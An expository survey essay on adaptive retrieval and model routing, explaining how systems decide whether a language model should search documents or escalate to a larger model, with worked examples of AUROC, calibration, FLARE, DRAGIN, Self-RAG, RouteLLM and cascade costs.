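# Adaptive retrieval and model routing as tests of whether language models know what they know

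## What does a decision to look something up or call a larger model reveal about self-knowledge?

Adaptive retrieval and model routing are two ways of giving a language model help only when it needs it. A language model answers from what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Sometimes this is not enough because the fact is obscure or newer than the training data, or because the problem is too hard for a model of that size. The software around the model can then search a collection of documents and add the passages it finds to the prompt (retrieval), or send the query to a larger, more expensive model (routing).

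Looking something up or calling a larger model takes extra time and money. Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026), in *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, ran GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 3,000 questions and counted tokens, the word fragments by which providers bill. Answering from memory took 529 tokens per question on average, and answering with up to five retrieved passages took 1,202. A designer who wants to avoid the extra cost has to predict, for each query, whether the model can answer without help. The decision therefore tests self-knowledge, a model's ability to tell which questions it can answer correctly. Outside the laboratory, a wrong prediction wastes money or sends a user a wrong answer.

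### One score and one threshold

Most of these systems have the same form. For a query *q* the system computes a knowledge score *s(q)*, a number meant to track how likely the model is to answer *q* correctly, and compares it with a threshold *t*:

*call for help if s(q) < t; otherwise let the model's own answer stand.*

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems*, write the same rule with the sign reversed, so that a high score means the query needs help. The call rate is the share of queries sent to the large model. Moving the threshold changes the call rate, and accuracy changes with it.

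Sah and colleagues built a simple system in which the model gives a provisional answer and a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the system searches if the score is below a threshold. They chose each model's threshold using separate validation questions and then kept it fixed. For GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best threshold was 1.0, so the system searched unless the model gave a score of 1.0. Other systems take the score from the probabilities of the words in an answer, from the model's internal activations, or from a separate classifier that reads only the query.

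Moslem and Kelleher's (2026) survey of systems that choose between models, *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, distinguishes routers from cascades. A router picks a model before any candidate has answered. In a cascade, the small model answers first, and the system escalates the query (sends it to the large model) if that answer looks unreliable. The cost of a query in a cascade includes every model invoked (*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, 2026). If the small model costs 1 cent per query and the large one 20 cents, a router that sends 30 of 100 queries to the large model spends 70 × 1 + 30 × 20 = 670 cents. A cascade that escalates the same 30 spends 100 × 1 + 30 × 20 = 700 cents. For the extra 30 cents, the cascade can judge an actual answer before deciding whether to escalate, while the router has only the question.

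Whichever way the system decides, a query ends in one of four outcomes.

| | The model alone would be right | The model alone would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System calls for help | Wasted help: the system pays, and the help may spoil a good answer | Needed help: the system pays, and gets a right answer if the help works |
| System does not call | Help rightly withheld: the system saves the cost | Help wrongly withheld: the user gets a cheap wrong answer |

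Unnecessary retrieval can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. *Know Before You Fetch* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) measured this with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on about 2,000 questions from the TriviaQA dataset. Without documents, the model got 54.1% right. When it was given five passages from a small pool prepared for each question, retrieval rescued 33.7% of all the questions (wrong before, right after) and harmed 3.7% (right before, wrong after). When the five passages came from an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages, retrieval rescued 14.7% and harmed 13.2%. Searching Wikipedia for every question would therefore spoil almost a quarter of the answers the model already had right. It would also fix only about a third of the wrong ones, which is why some designers try to predict whether help will improve the answer instead of whether the model will fail without it.

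### Ranking and calibration

A knowledge score can be good in two separate ways. It can rank the queries the model will get right above the ones it will get wrong, and its values can be accurate, so that the model correctly answers 70% of the queries scored 0.7.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen query the model answers correctly has a higher score than a randomly chosen query it answers wrongly, so random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. If the model gets two queries right, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong, with scores of 0.7 and 0.2, then three of the four right–wrong pairs are in the correct order (all but 0.6 and 0.7), and the AUROC is 0.75.

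Calibration measures how well a model's confidence values match its accuracy. If a model gives ten answers at 0.7 confidence and seven are right, its confidence is calibrated at that level. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. If a model gives 100 answers at 0.9, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 0.5, of which 40 are right, the gaps are 0.2 and 0.1, and the ECE is 0.15. Relabelling the 0.9s as 0.7 and the 0.5s as 0.4 would bring the ECE to zero without changing how the queries rank by confidence.

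Well-calibrated confidence scores don't necessarily distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and the reverse is also true. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that is right 60% of the time and assigns a score of 0.6 to every query. Its scores are perfectly calibrated but don't help the system identify which queries need help. In practice, it is more common for scores to be poorly calibrated but still useful for comparing answers. In the test by Sah and colleagues, GPT-5.5 stated an average confidence of 0.849, but only 36.4% of its answers exactly matched the reference. Exact matching rejects some right answers for their wording, so the true gap is probably smaller, but still likely large. Answers with higher stated confidence were generally better.

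### The first predictors of "do I know this?"

The idea of training a model to predict its own success goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers randomly sampled 30 answers from a model for each TriviaQA question and used the share that were correct to measure whether it knew the answer. If 20 of the 30 were right, the training set got 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They then added a small output to the model and fine-tuned the whole model to predict the label from the question alone. They called this prediction P(IK), for the probability that "I know".

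A predictor trained only on trivia worked well on new trivia questions. For the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, it reached an AUROC of 0.864 with very good calibration. Unfamiliar queries, usually called out-of-distribution, were a harder test because they were of a kind absent from the data used to fit the score, threshold or router. The predictor's AUROC was 0.928 on arithmetic, but just 0.687 on writing Python functions, 0.624 on school mathematics problems and 0.606 on LAMBADA, a task of completing passages from stories. Calibration suffered more than the ranking of queries. On LAMBADA the predictor gave low scores to everything, whether or not the model could do it. Adding arithmetic, Python and LAMBADA to the training data raised the AUROC to 0.853 on LAMBADA and to 0.752 on the school mathematics problems, which were still absent from training.

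In the same study, the researchers asked a model which state's rodeo hall of fame was founded in 2013. P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when they placed a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although they had trained the predictor only on questions without accompanying text.

A score like this might measure how hard a question is for anyone, which is not self-knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues tried to separate the two by comparing two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text, using only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only A could answer and 0.408 on those only B could answer. Model B's averages were 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. Each model's average was therefore about six percentage points higher on the questions only it could answer. I read this as evidence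 of some self-knowledge mixed with much shared difficulty, and Kadavath and colleagues also call for improvement on this result.

Later work gives mixed evidence of self-knowledge. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict whether the model would succeed before it had written a word. On competition mathematics problems, the probes predicted the model's failures better than difficulty ratings based on students' results, so they were picking up something specific to the model. But the predictions got worse as the model reasoned for longer. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model with adjustable reasoning effort, accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% at low effort to 92.0% at high effort, while the AUROC of a simple linear probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe reached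 0.76 at high effort, which suggests that the signal was still there but harder to read.

### The policies a score has to beat

An AUROC above 0.5 shows that a knowledge score contains some information. To be useful in a working system, the score must also outperform three policies that use no score: never calling for help, always calling for help, and calling for help on a random share of queries. The random policy must use the same amount of resources as the score-based one.

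Sah and colleagues ran this comparison for retrieval. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Mean F1 | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0.401 | 529 |
| Always search | 0.467 | 1,202 |
| Search the same number of questions, chosen at random | 0.459 | 1,037 |
| Search when stated confidence is low | 0.483 | 1,540 |
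| Oracle | 0.523 | 1,055 |

The oracle is an imaginary decision-maker that always makes the better choice, so its gain is the most any score could achieve. Confidence beat the random choice in 17 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, but it used 28% more tokens than always searching because the model had to produce a provisional answer first.

Some of that quality gain can't come from self-knowledge. On the Natural Questions dataset, the system searched for 98.8% of GPT-5.5's 500 questions, skipping only six, and still beat always searching by 0.034. This was one of only two combinations where its advantage was statistically significant. Even if all six answers had gone from entirely wrong to entirely right, the average would have risen by only 0.012. The rest must come from differences in how the calls ran, such as the prompts, failed requests or random variation. Sah and colleagues note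 that their random policy leaves out the provisional-answer step. Their cleaner evidence is that low confidence picked out the questions where searching helped with an AUROC of 0.628.

Dong and colleagues give an exact expression for what a score adds over chance. Let *D(q)* be +1 if help rescues the answer to *q*, −1 if it harms it, and 0 if it changes nothing. The advantage over a random policy that helps the same share of queries is

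*share helped × (average D among the helped queries − average D among all queries).*

If help improves accuracy by 0.30 on average, but by 0.50 on the half of the queries that the score selects, the advantage over helping a random half is 0.5 × (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.10.

When the budget allowed one passage for every two queries, using the model's confidence to decide when to search beat the best simple policy in all seven of the study's main settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 percentage points. But the confidence score requires a draft answer, which takes time. For Qwen3-8B on the TriviaQA pools, the draft took 107 milliseconds and fetching and reading one passage took 146, so the system had to skip the search on 73% of queries to break even on time. At equal latency, using confidence still did better in three of the seven settings.

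Researchers choose benchmark questions that have a clear answer to mark against, so benchmarks mostly leave out the ambiguous queries that real users send. Lin and colleagues point out that ambiguity calls for a clarifying question, whereas missing knowledge calls for retrieval or a stronger model. A single low score doesn't distinguish the two. Users also send unfamiliar queries, for which nobody has tuned the threshold.

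### What final accuracy mixes together

The demanding test does not measure self-knowledge alone, because the accuracy of the whole system also depends on the quality of the help. Dong and colleagues gave the same model the same TriviaQA questions, with the same confidence scores computed before any search, and changed only the source of the passages. The model's self-knowledge was therefore identical in both cases, but with a budget of two passages per query, choosing by confidence gained 1.1 points over the best simple policy on the prepared pools and 5.1 points on Wikipedia.

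The reason is headroom, the oracle's accuracy minus that of the best fixed policy. Dong and colleagues prove that, when the budget is unlimited, headroom for the choice between searching and not searching equals the rescue rate or the harm rate, whichever is smaller. On the pools the harm rate was 3.7%, so always searching came within 3.7 points of the oracle. On Wikipedia the headroom was 13.2 points.

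The strength of the large model distorts routing results in the same way. Suppose a small model gets 60% of queries right. A router with perfect self-knowledge escalates exactly the 40% the small model would get wrong. If the large model can fix a quarter of those, the system reaches 70% accuracy. Another system escalates a random 40%, using no self-knowledge, to a large model that is right 95% of the time, and reaches 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 95% = 74%. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the router separately, by the AUROC with which its score predicts whether the small model would answer correctly.

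That measure requires the small model's answer to every query, including those sent elsewhere, and someone has to grade them all. Researchers can do this on a benchmark, but a deployed router's logs usually contain only the answer from the model that was used. Moslem and Kelleher note the same limitation in the data used to train some routers. When the large model answered, researchers can't tell from the logs whether the small one would have been right, and so whether the call was needed.

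## How does a system decide that a model should look something up?

Designers of adaptive retrieval have tried six kinds of evidence for the knowledge score that a system compares with a threshold. Each gives a different retrieval trigger, the rule or score that determines whether the system fetches documents. The triggers differ in how much computation they need, mainly because some require the model to write more before the system can decide.

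| What the trigger uses | When the system decides | Work for the answering model before the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the question | Before the model starts | None |
| A record of past questions | Before the model starts | None, or one short call |
| Token probabilities | While the model writes | A draft of a sentence or the start of an answer |
| Agreement between answers | After several attempts | Several answers |
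| Internal activations | After the model reads the question, or after a draft | One reading, or one draft |
| Trained behaviour | At any point in the model's reasoning | A few tokens |

Two questions from *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering* (Dey, Ounis and McDonald, 2026) are useful for comparing triggers. One asks for the head coach of Forest Green Rovers, a small English football club that few texts mention. The other asks for the head coach of Chelsea, a famous club that has had several in a few years.

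### Judging from the question alone

The methods that take the least computation decide whether to look something up without running the answering model. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) started from the idea that models memorise facts people often write about. To build PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions, they took facts from the database Wikidata and turned each into a question with a template such as "Who was the director of ...?". They measured popularity by the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. For GPT-3 davinci-003, the strongest model they tested, the correlation between the logarithm of popularity and a correct answer was roughly 0.4. On the 4,000 least popular questions, this model got 19% right and a 20-billion-parameter model got 16%.

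Their system searches if the subject's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, is below a threshold. Each type of fact has its own threshold, because models remember some types better than others. To set one, the researchers answered a set of development questions with and without a retrieved paragraph. They then chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy when the system used the retrieval-based answers below it and the answers from memory above it. Deciding whether to search then requires only the page views, which Wikipedia supplies on request, and no model call. Skipping unnecessary searches also shortens the prompts, and with GPT-3 it cut the cost by about half.

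Suppose the threshold for coaching questions is 20,000 views a month, the Forest Green Rovers page gets 8,000, and Chelsea's gets 500,000 (all three numbers are invented). The system searches for the Forest Green Rovers coach and lets the model answer the Chelsea question from memory. The search is sensible, but answering the Chelsea question from memory is risky because much of the text about Chelsea names coaches who have since left.

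A subject's popularity is the same whichever model is answering, so only the threshold for searching depends on the model. With a keyword search engine, GPT-3 davinci-003 searched on 40% of PopQA questions, while small models searched on almost all of them because their memory did better than search on few questions. Popularity is therefore closer to measuring the difficulty that models share, which Kadavath and colleagues tried to separate from self-knowledge, than to measuring self-knowledge. It also fails to predict accuracy for some types of fact, such as which country something is in. Models answered these questions accurately for obscure and famous subjects alike, apparently because they can often guess the answer from the name.

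The method also has a practical problem, because the software must work out what each question is about. Mallen and colleagues knew the subject of every PopQA question because they wrote the questions from templates. A second dataset had no such labels, so they could use only the 82% of questions whose subject matched a single Wikidata entry. *Rowen* (2024), which proposes a different trigger, reports that the popularity rule did badly on TruthfulQA, where some questions don't name any person, place or thing.

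Popularity also gives only a yes-or-no decision, while some questions need several searches. Jeong, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive-RAG*, therefore built a system with three routes:

- Route A sends the question straight to the model. "Paris is the capital of what?" belongs here.
- Route B makes one search and gives the model the passages along with the question.
- Route C alternates between searching and writing. The model uses each intermediate answer to look for the next piece of evidence. An example is a question about when the people who captured Malakoff reached the region around Philipsburg, which takes four steps of reasoning.

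A small language model reads the question and picks the route. To train it, the researchers ran all three routes on the training questions and labelled each question with the simplest route that answered it correctly. If all three routes failed, they labelled the question B if its dataset's questions can be answered from one document, and C if the dataset's designers wrote questions that need several. Labelling takes a lot of computation, with at least three attempts at each training question and several calls for route C. After that, each routing decision takes one pass through the small model.

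The fallback labels weaken the link with self-knowledge because, when every route failed, the label records which dataset the question came from, and the classifier can learn that from the dataset's style. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic labels may contain errors.

### Keeping a record of what the model got right

Another approach is to test the answering model on many questions in advance and then compare each new question with the results. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) call this SKR in *Self-Knowledge Guided Retrieval Augmentation for Large Language Models*. The model answers each training question twice, once from memory and once with retrieved Wikipedia passages. The question goes into the "known" group if the answer from memory is at least as good, and into the "unknown" group if the passages improve the answer. The researchers discard questions that the model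 gets wrong both ways, so "unknown" means that retrieval fixed the answer.

They tried four ways of judging a new question. The simplest was to ask the model, "Do you need additional information to answer this question?" The second was to ask the same question after showing the model a few examples from both groups. The third was to train a classifier, based on the small language model BERT, to predict the group from the question's text. The fourth was to find the most similar questions in the record and see which group they were in.

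The nearest-neighbour method corrects for the sizes of the groups. If the record holds *m* known and *n* unknown questions, and *l* of the *k* nearest neighbours are known, the model answers from memory only if

*l / (k − l) ≥ m / n.*

Suppose the record holds 600 known and 200 unknown questions, a ratio of 3. Of the eight questions closest to a new one, five are known and three unknown, a ratio of about 1.7. The system searches, even though most of the neighbours are known, because the model does worse on questions like this one than it does on average.

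Both prompting methods add a call to the answering model for every question. The classifier and the neighbour search don't need this call, and they use the whole record, whereas a prompt has room for only a few examples. Building the record beforehand takes two answers and one search per training question, and the record applies only to the model that produced it. Asking the model directly gave the worst average results of the four methods. *CCSK* (2025) is a later method in this line of work, in which the model also relates its internal information to the external information.

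Systems still use the direct question in a different form. Sah and colleagues used the model's stated confidence, which is much the same except that a number lets the designer choose a threshold.

### Watching the probabilities while the model writes

A model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The software can often read these numbers at no extra cost, and a low one may mean that the model is guessing. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, used them in a method called FLARE, which they designed for long answers, where the need for a fact may only appear halfway through. For each sentence:

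1. The model drafts the sentence without any documents.
2. If every token in the draft has a probability at or above the threshold, the sentence stays.
3. Otherwise, the system turns the draft into a search query and fetches documents.
4. The model rewrites the sentence with the documents in the prompt, and the system moves on to the next one.

Using the draft as the query is useful because it shows what the model is about to claim, but an error in the draft can misdirect the search. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a draft that says Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, when the right answer is the University of Delaware. A search with the whole sentence may return pages about Pennsylvania. To avoid this, FLARE can delete the low-probability words from the query, or have another model write a question whose answer would be the doubtful phrase ("Which university did Joe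 Biden attend?"). On 2WikiMultihopQA, a dataset of questions that combine two facts, deleting the doubtful words raised exact-match accuracy from 48.8% to 51.0%.

The system never searches at a threshold of 0 and searches for every sentence at a threshold of 1. When the researchers varied the threshold, accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA stopped improving once more than 60% of sentences triggered a search. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no commonsense questions, accuracy fell when more than 50% of sentences triggered one, which they attributed to noise from unnecessary documents.

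The amount of computation depends on how often a sentence triggers a search. If three sentences in a five-sentence answer do, the model writes eight sentences, including three rewrites, and the system makes three searches. In a simple implementation, the model also reprocesses the earlier text after each search, because the new documents go in front of it. For a short answer with one obvious fact to look up, a single search at the start would take less computation.

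A low probability can also mean that there were several good ways to phrase the sentence. "Founded" and "established" may split the probability between them even if the model is certain of the date that follows. Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, tried to filter out this kind of uncertainty by multiplying three numbers for each token:

*score = entropy × attention × content.*

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is zero if the model is certain and about 0.69 if the probability is split evenly between two tokens. Attention is the largest weight that any later token gives to the token being scored, so it shows how much the rest of the text depends on that token. Content is 0 for common function words such as "the" and 1 for everything else. A surname with an entropy of 1.2 and a top attention weight of 0.5 would score 1.2 × 0.5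 × 1 = 0.6, while "the" would score 0 however uncertain the model was about it.

If any token's score passes the threshold, the system cuts the text back to that token and searches. The query is made up of the earlier words, from anywhere in the text, to which that token gave the most attention weight. The model then continues from the cut with the retrieved documents in its prompt. Because the attention weight used in the score comes from later tokens, the model has to write past a token before the system can score it, and that extra text is discarded if the system searches.

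In the researchers' tests, DRAGIN usually searched more often than FLARE. With Llama-2 13B, an open-weight model from 2023, DRAGIN made 2.6 searches per question on 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with 1.6 for FLARE. On IIRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, DRAGIN made fewer searches than FLARE, 2.8 compared with 5.5. DRAGIN needs the model's attention weights, so it works with open-weight models but not with services that hide those weights. *IntrAgent* (2026), which builds an agent for literature review, still uses DRAGIN as the baseline for retrieval during writing.

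*L-RAG* (Voloshyn, 2026) is a simpler version of the same idea. It gives the model a short summary of the source document and averages the entropy over the first few tokens of its answer. If the average is above a threshold, the system fetches three detailed passages and the model starts again, which roughly doubles the generation work for that query. In a test with 500 questions and Phi-2, a small open model, a threshold of 1.0 avoided 26% of the searches. For every 100 questions, the system therefore made 74 searches and the model started 174 answers, compared with 100 of each if it always searched. Voloshyn calculates that this saves time only when a search takes more than half a second. The saving is small partly because the entropy was high even when the model was right. It averaged 1.72 for correct answers and 2.20 for wrong ones, both well above the threshold.

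### Asking several times and comparing the answers

Token probabilities measure uncertainty about words, and designers usually want uncertainty about facts. One way to get closer is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and check whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy turns this into a number. The system groups the answers that mean the same thing, works out each group's share *p*, and computes

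*−Σ p ln p.*

Suppose a model is asked ten times who coaches Forest Green Rovers, and four answers give one name, three a second, two a third and one a fourth. The semantic entropy of these answers is 1.28. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if they all differed. A system with a threshold of 1 would therefore search.

The Chelsea question could easily give the same split, with the ten answers divided among four people who have all held the job. The score would still be 1.28, although the model's training data contains a great deal about Chelsea's coaches and almost nothing about those of Forest Green Rovers. Semantic entropy also misses confident mistakes. If the model gives the same former coach all ten times, the score is 0 and the system doesn't search.

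*Rowen* tries to make agreement between answers more informative by comparing them across languages in one variant, across models in another, and both ways in a third. A model that repeats a mistake in English might not make it in another language. Comparing different models can catch errors that one model makes consistently, but the signal then comes partly from outside the answering model, so a good decision is weaker evidence that the model knows its own limits.

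Sampling takes a lot of computation because the model must write, say, ten answers, and the system must then decide which of them mean the same thing, all before any search. Short factual answers need less computation, but for a page-long answer the method would take far more than searching every time. Still, general-purpose uncertainty measures of this kind have performed well against specialised triggers. *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) compared 27 established uncertainty measures with eight methods designed for adaptive retrieval and found that the established ones gave similar answer quality more efficiently.

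### Reading the model's internal activations

A hidden-state probe, like those Lugoloobi and colleagues trained, might provide the information in repeated answers without the system having to generate them. Running the model already produces the activations, so the probe adds very little computation.

In *Probing-RAG* (2024), the model writes an answer, and a probe uses the model's activations during the writing to decide whether the system should search again. The paper tests this on Gemma-2B, an open model with 18 layers, with probes on the even-numbered layers from the sixth upwards, because earlier work had found that the lower layers mostly hold low-level information. The probe itself takes little compute, but each check requires the model to write an answer, which takes more compute and is discarded if the system searches again.

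*SeaKR* (Yao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses uncertainty measured from the model's internal states at three points. It searches when uncertainty is high, keeps the retrieved passage that lowers uncertainty most, and, for questions that need several searches, uses uncertainty to help choose between ways of combining the evidence. Comparing passages this way takes more computation than a single check, because the model has to process each candidate. But it gives some protection against useless passages, which a trigger based only on the question can't provide.

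Dey and colleagues propose separate probes for the two football questions. The first estimates how often the relevant fact appeared in the model's training text, and a low estimate means the knowledge is missing. The second estimates how evenly the training text is divided between competing answers, measured by entropy. Both use the model's activations from a single pass over the question, before it writes anything.

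If the training text names one coach for Forest Green Rovers in three places, the count is very low and the entropy is 0 because there is only one candidate, so the system searches. If it names four Chelsea coaches 4,000, 3,000, 2,000 and 1,000 times, the count is high and the entropy is 1.28, so the system gives the model more time to reason instead of searching, perhaps to work out which coach was appointed most recently. If the count is high and the entropy is low, the model answers directly.

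The distinction is useful, but the Chelsea case shows a weakness. More reasoning can help a model choose the most recent coach it has read about, but only a search can find one appointed after the training text was collected. A system that responds to conflict only by reasoning longer will therefore give outdated answers about facts that keep changing.

Training the first probe also requires counts of how often facts occur in the model's training text, which are hard to get when the developer doesn't publish that text. Mallen and colleagues used Wikipedia page views to estimate a similar quantity, how much people write about a subject.

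The probes are still a proposal. Dey and colleagues' preliminary results come from two triggers, one based on semantic entropy and one on a weighted measure of token entropy, tested with Llama-2 7B on the Natural Questions dataset. Both triggers did better than never searching and always searching, but the experiment doesn't show whether probes can distinguish missing knowledge from conflicting knowledge.

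### Training the model to search

In every method so far, software outside the model decides when to search, but a model can also be trained to request documents itself. *Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) adds special tokens to a model's vocabulary so that it can write decisions and judgements into its output. Before each segment of an answer, the model outputs a token that means search, don't search, or continue with the passages already retrieved. With other tokens, it rates whether a passage is relevant, whether the passage supports the segment, and whether the whole answer is useful.

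*Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026), which uses Self-RAG as a baseline, describes its training. A separate critic model first inserts the special tokens into training examples. The answering model then learns from more than 150,000 of these examples to write the tokens itself, so the critic isn't needed afterwards. The search decision takes one token, which is far less computation than drafting a sentence or sampling ten answers. The rest of the process takes substantial computation because the system retrieves up to ten passages per query, processes them in parallel, and uses the judgement tokens to choose between possible continuations.

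Self-RAG still has something like a knowledge score in the probability of the "yes" token, which a designer could compare with a threshold. That probability measures how closely the situation resembles the ones in which the critic recommended a search, which may or may not match what the answering model knows.

A trained model can also check the results after searching. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Corrective RAG, in which an evaluator grades each retrieved document as correct, ambiguous or incorrect. If none is correct, the system searches the web. Because this decision depends on the quality of the documents, it doesn't test the model's self-knowledge.

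Search agents trained by reinforcement learning go further than Self-RAG. In *Search-R1* (2025), the model reasons in text and can search by writing a query between two markers. Software runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model continues reasoning. It can search again if the results raise a new question or are useless. An early version of FLARE tried to get similar behaviour by giving GPT-3.5 instructions and examples of search commands, but Jiang and colleagues found the resulting queries unreliable.

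*ReSearch* (2025) trains this behaviour using rewards based on the final outcome, without worked examples of reasoning or labels marking questions as known or unknown. The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times, scores the attempts, and makes the better-than-average ones more likely in future. If the model tends to fail on questions about obscure football clubs without a search and succeed with one, training will push it towards searching when asked about them.

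The drawback is that the system no longer has one score to compare with a threshold. The tendency to search is spread across the model's weights and can change with every sentence of reasoning. A designer can halve the number of searches in a FLARE system by changing one setting, but with a trained agent has to change the instructions or train the model again. If the training reward depends only on the final answer, an unnecessary search doesn't lower the reward unless it spoils the answer, so training gives the model little reason to avoid such searches. A designer can subtract a penalty for each search, but the size of the penalty then helps determine when the model searches.

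Researchers can still test a trained agent's self-knowledge, though less directly. They have to make the agent answer the same questions without searching, grade those answers, and check whether it chose to search on the questions it got wrong. This gives the four outcomes of a call for help (searched or not, right or wrong without searching), but calculating an AUROC also requires a continuous measure, such as the agent's stated confidence.

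The move towards agents is well under way. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of systems that carry out long research tasks, treats agentic search as the first stage of the field and reinforcement learning as one of the three main ways to improve such systems, along with prompting and supervised training. It also lists the timing of retrieval among the open challenges. The older triggers are still used as baselines and as inexpensive additions to systems whose designers can't retrain the model.

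Having an agent state its confidence may not be enough to fix the problem. Lin and colleagues recorded the confidence that four models stated at successive points in tasks of up to 50 steps. This confidence did not consistently outperform a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far.

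## How does a system decide to send a query to a larger model?

A system that chooses between models compares a score with a threshold, much as an adaptive retrieval system does. Routers and cascades compute the score at different moments, which changes what they pay. If the system escalates a share *w* of its queries, the average cost per query is

*router: (1 − w) × small + w × large*

*cascade: small + check + w × large*

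Here "small" and "large" are the costs of one answer from each model, and "check" is the cost of judging the small model's answer. A router takes some computation too, but very little. Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) built four routers in *RouteLLM*, and the most expensive added no more than 0.4% to the cost of generating an answer with GPT-4.

*AutoMix* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) sets the cost of a small-model answer at 1 unit, the check at another unit, and a GPT-4 answer at 60 to 200 units, depending on the small model. At 60 units and 30% escalation, a cascade costs 1 + 1 + 18 = 20 units per query, only 1.3 units more than a router, which costs 0.7 + 18 = 18.7. Always calling the large model costs 60. If the large model cost only 3 units, the cascade would cost 2.9, almost as much as always calling the large model, while the router would cost 1.6. *AutoMix* reports that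 its cascade began to give good gains on many datasets once the large model cost ten times as much as the small one. A cascade is also slower on the queries it escalates, because the user waits for the draft and the check before the large model starts.

When a router chooses the large model, the system pays for a complete answer. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) criticises this approach because the system can't buy only part of the large model's help.

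### Predicting which of two models would do better

In *Hybrid LLM*, Ding, Mallick and colleagues (2024) train a router to predict the gap in quality between two models. For each training query, they draw several answers from each model and score them with BARTScore, an automatic measure of how well a text matches a reference. The query's label is the probability that the small model's answer scores at least as high as the large model's, after allowing for a margin. If the small model meets this standard in seven of ten comparisons, the label is 0.7. They then train DeBERTa, a language model far smaller than either candidate, to predict this label from the query alone. The designer sets a threshold on the prediction and can change it at any time to trade quality for cost.

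Ding and colleagues report up to 40% fewer calls to the large model with no drop in quality, but that figure depends heavily on the two models. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) compares two pairs, with 40% of queries going to the small model in each. Quality didn't fall with Llama-2 7B and Llama-2 13B, but it fell by 2.9% with Llama-2 13B and GPT-3.5-turbo. If the 7B and 13B models perform about equally well, even sending a random 40% of queries to the 7B model would reduce quality only slightly.

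Ong and colleagues trained their routers on about 80,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where a user submits a prompt, gets responses from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Each pair of models accounted for less than 0.1% of the votes on average, so they sorted the models into ten tiers by their Arena rating. The top two tiers became the "large" group and the third tier became the "small" group. They kept each query and the winner as training data but left out the responses.

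From this the router learns the probability that the large model would win on a query, and applies the rule

*send q to the large model if P(large wins | q) ≥ α.*

The threshold α lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value sends fewer queries to the large model. One of the four routers uses matrix factorisation, a technique from recommender systems. It gives each model a quality score δ for the query and turns the difference into a probability:

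*P(large wins | q) = 1 / (1 + e^−(δ_large(q) − δ_small(q))).*

If the scores are 2.0 and 1.2, the probability is 0.69. The router calls the large model at a threshold of α = 0.6 and keeps the small one at α = 0.75.

Another of the four routers compares a new query with every query in the training data. It weights each past vote by 10^(1+S), where S is the similarity between the two queries, so a vote on a near-identical query (S = 1) counts ten times as much as a vote on an unrelated one (S = 0). It then uses the weighted votes to rate the two groups of models. This router needs no training, but it has to repeat the calculation for each query. It handled 2.9 requests per second, against 155 for matrix factorisation. The last two routers are language models, BERT and Llama 3 8B, which Ong and colleagues fine-tuned to predict the winner.

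People can prefer a response for its style, and they can prefer one of two responses even when both are wrong. The probability that the large model wins is therefore not the same as the probability that the small model is right.

### Choosing among many models

A system with a dozen models to choose from needs a prediction for each of them. Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, set out the common rule. For each candidate model *m*, the router predicts a reward, such as the probability of a correct answer, and a cost in dollars. It then picks the model with the highest value of

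*predicted reward(q, m) − λ × predicted cost(q, m).*

The number λ determines how much accuracy the designer will give up to save a dollar. At λ = 10, saving one cent is worth ten percentage points of accuracy. In this invented example, each value of λ leads to a different choice:

| Model | Predicted reward | Predicted cost | Value at λ = 1 | Value at λ = 10 | Value at λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
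| Small | 0.62 | $0.0002 | 0.620 | 0.618 | **0.600** |
| Medium | 0.74 | $0.002 | 0.738 | **0.720** | 0.540 |
| Large | 0.90 | $0.02 | **0.880** | 0.700 | −1.100 |

With only two models, the rule sends the query to the large one if its predicted advantage in reward is greater than λ times the difference in cost. λ therefore sets the threshold for how much predicted reward the large model must add per extra dollar.

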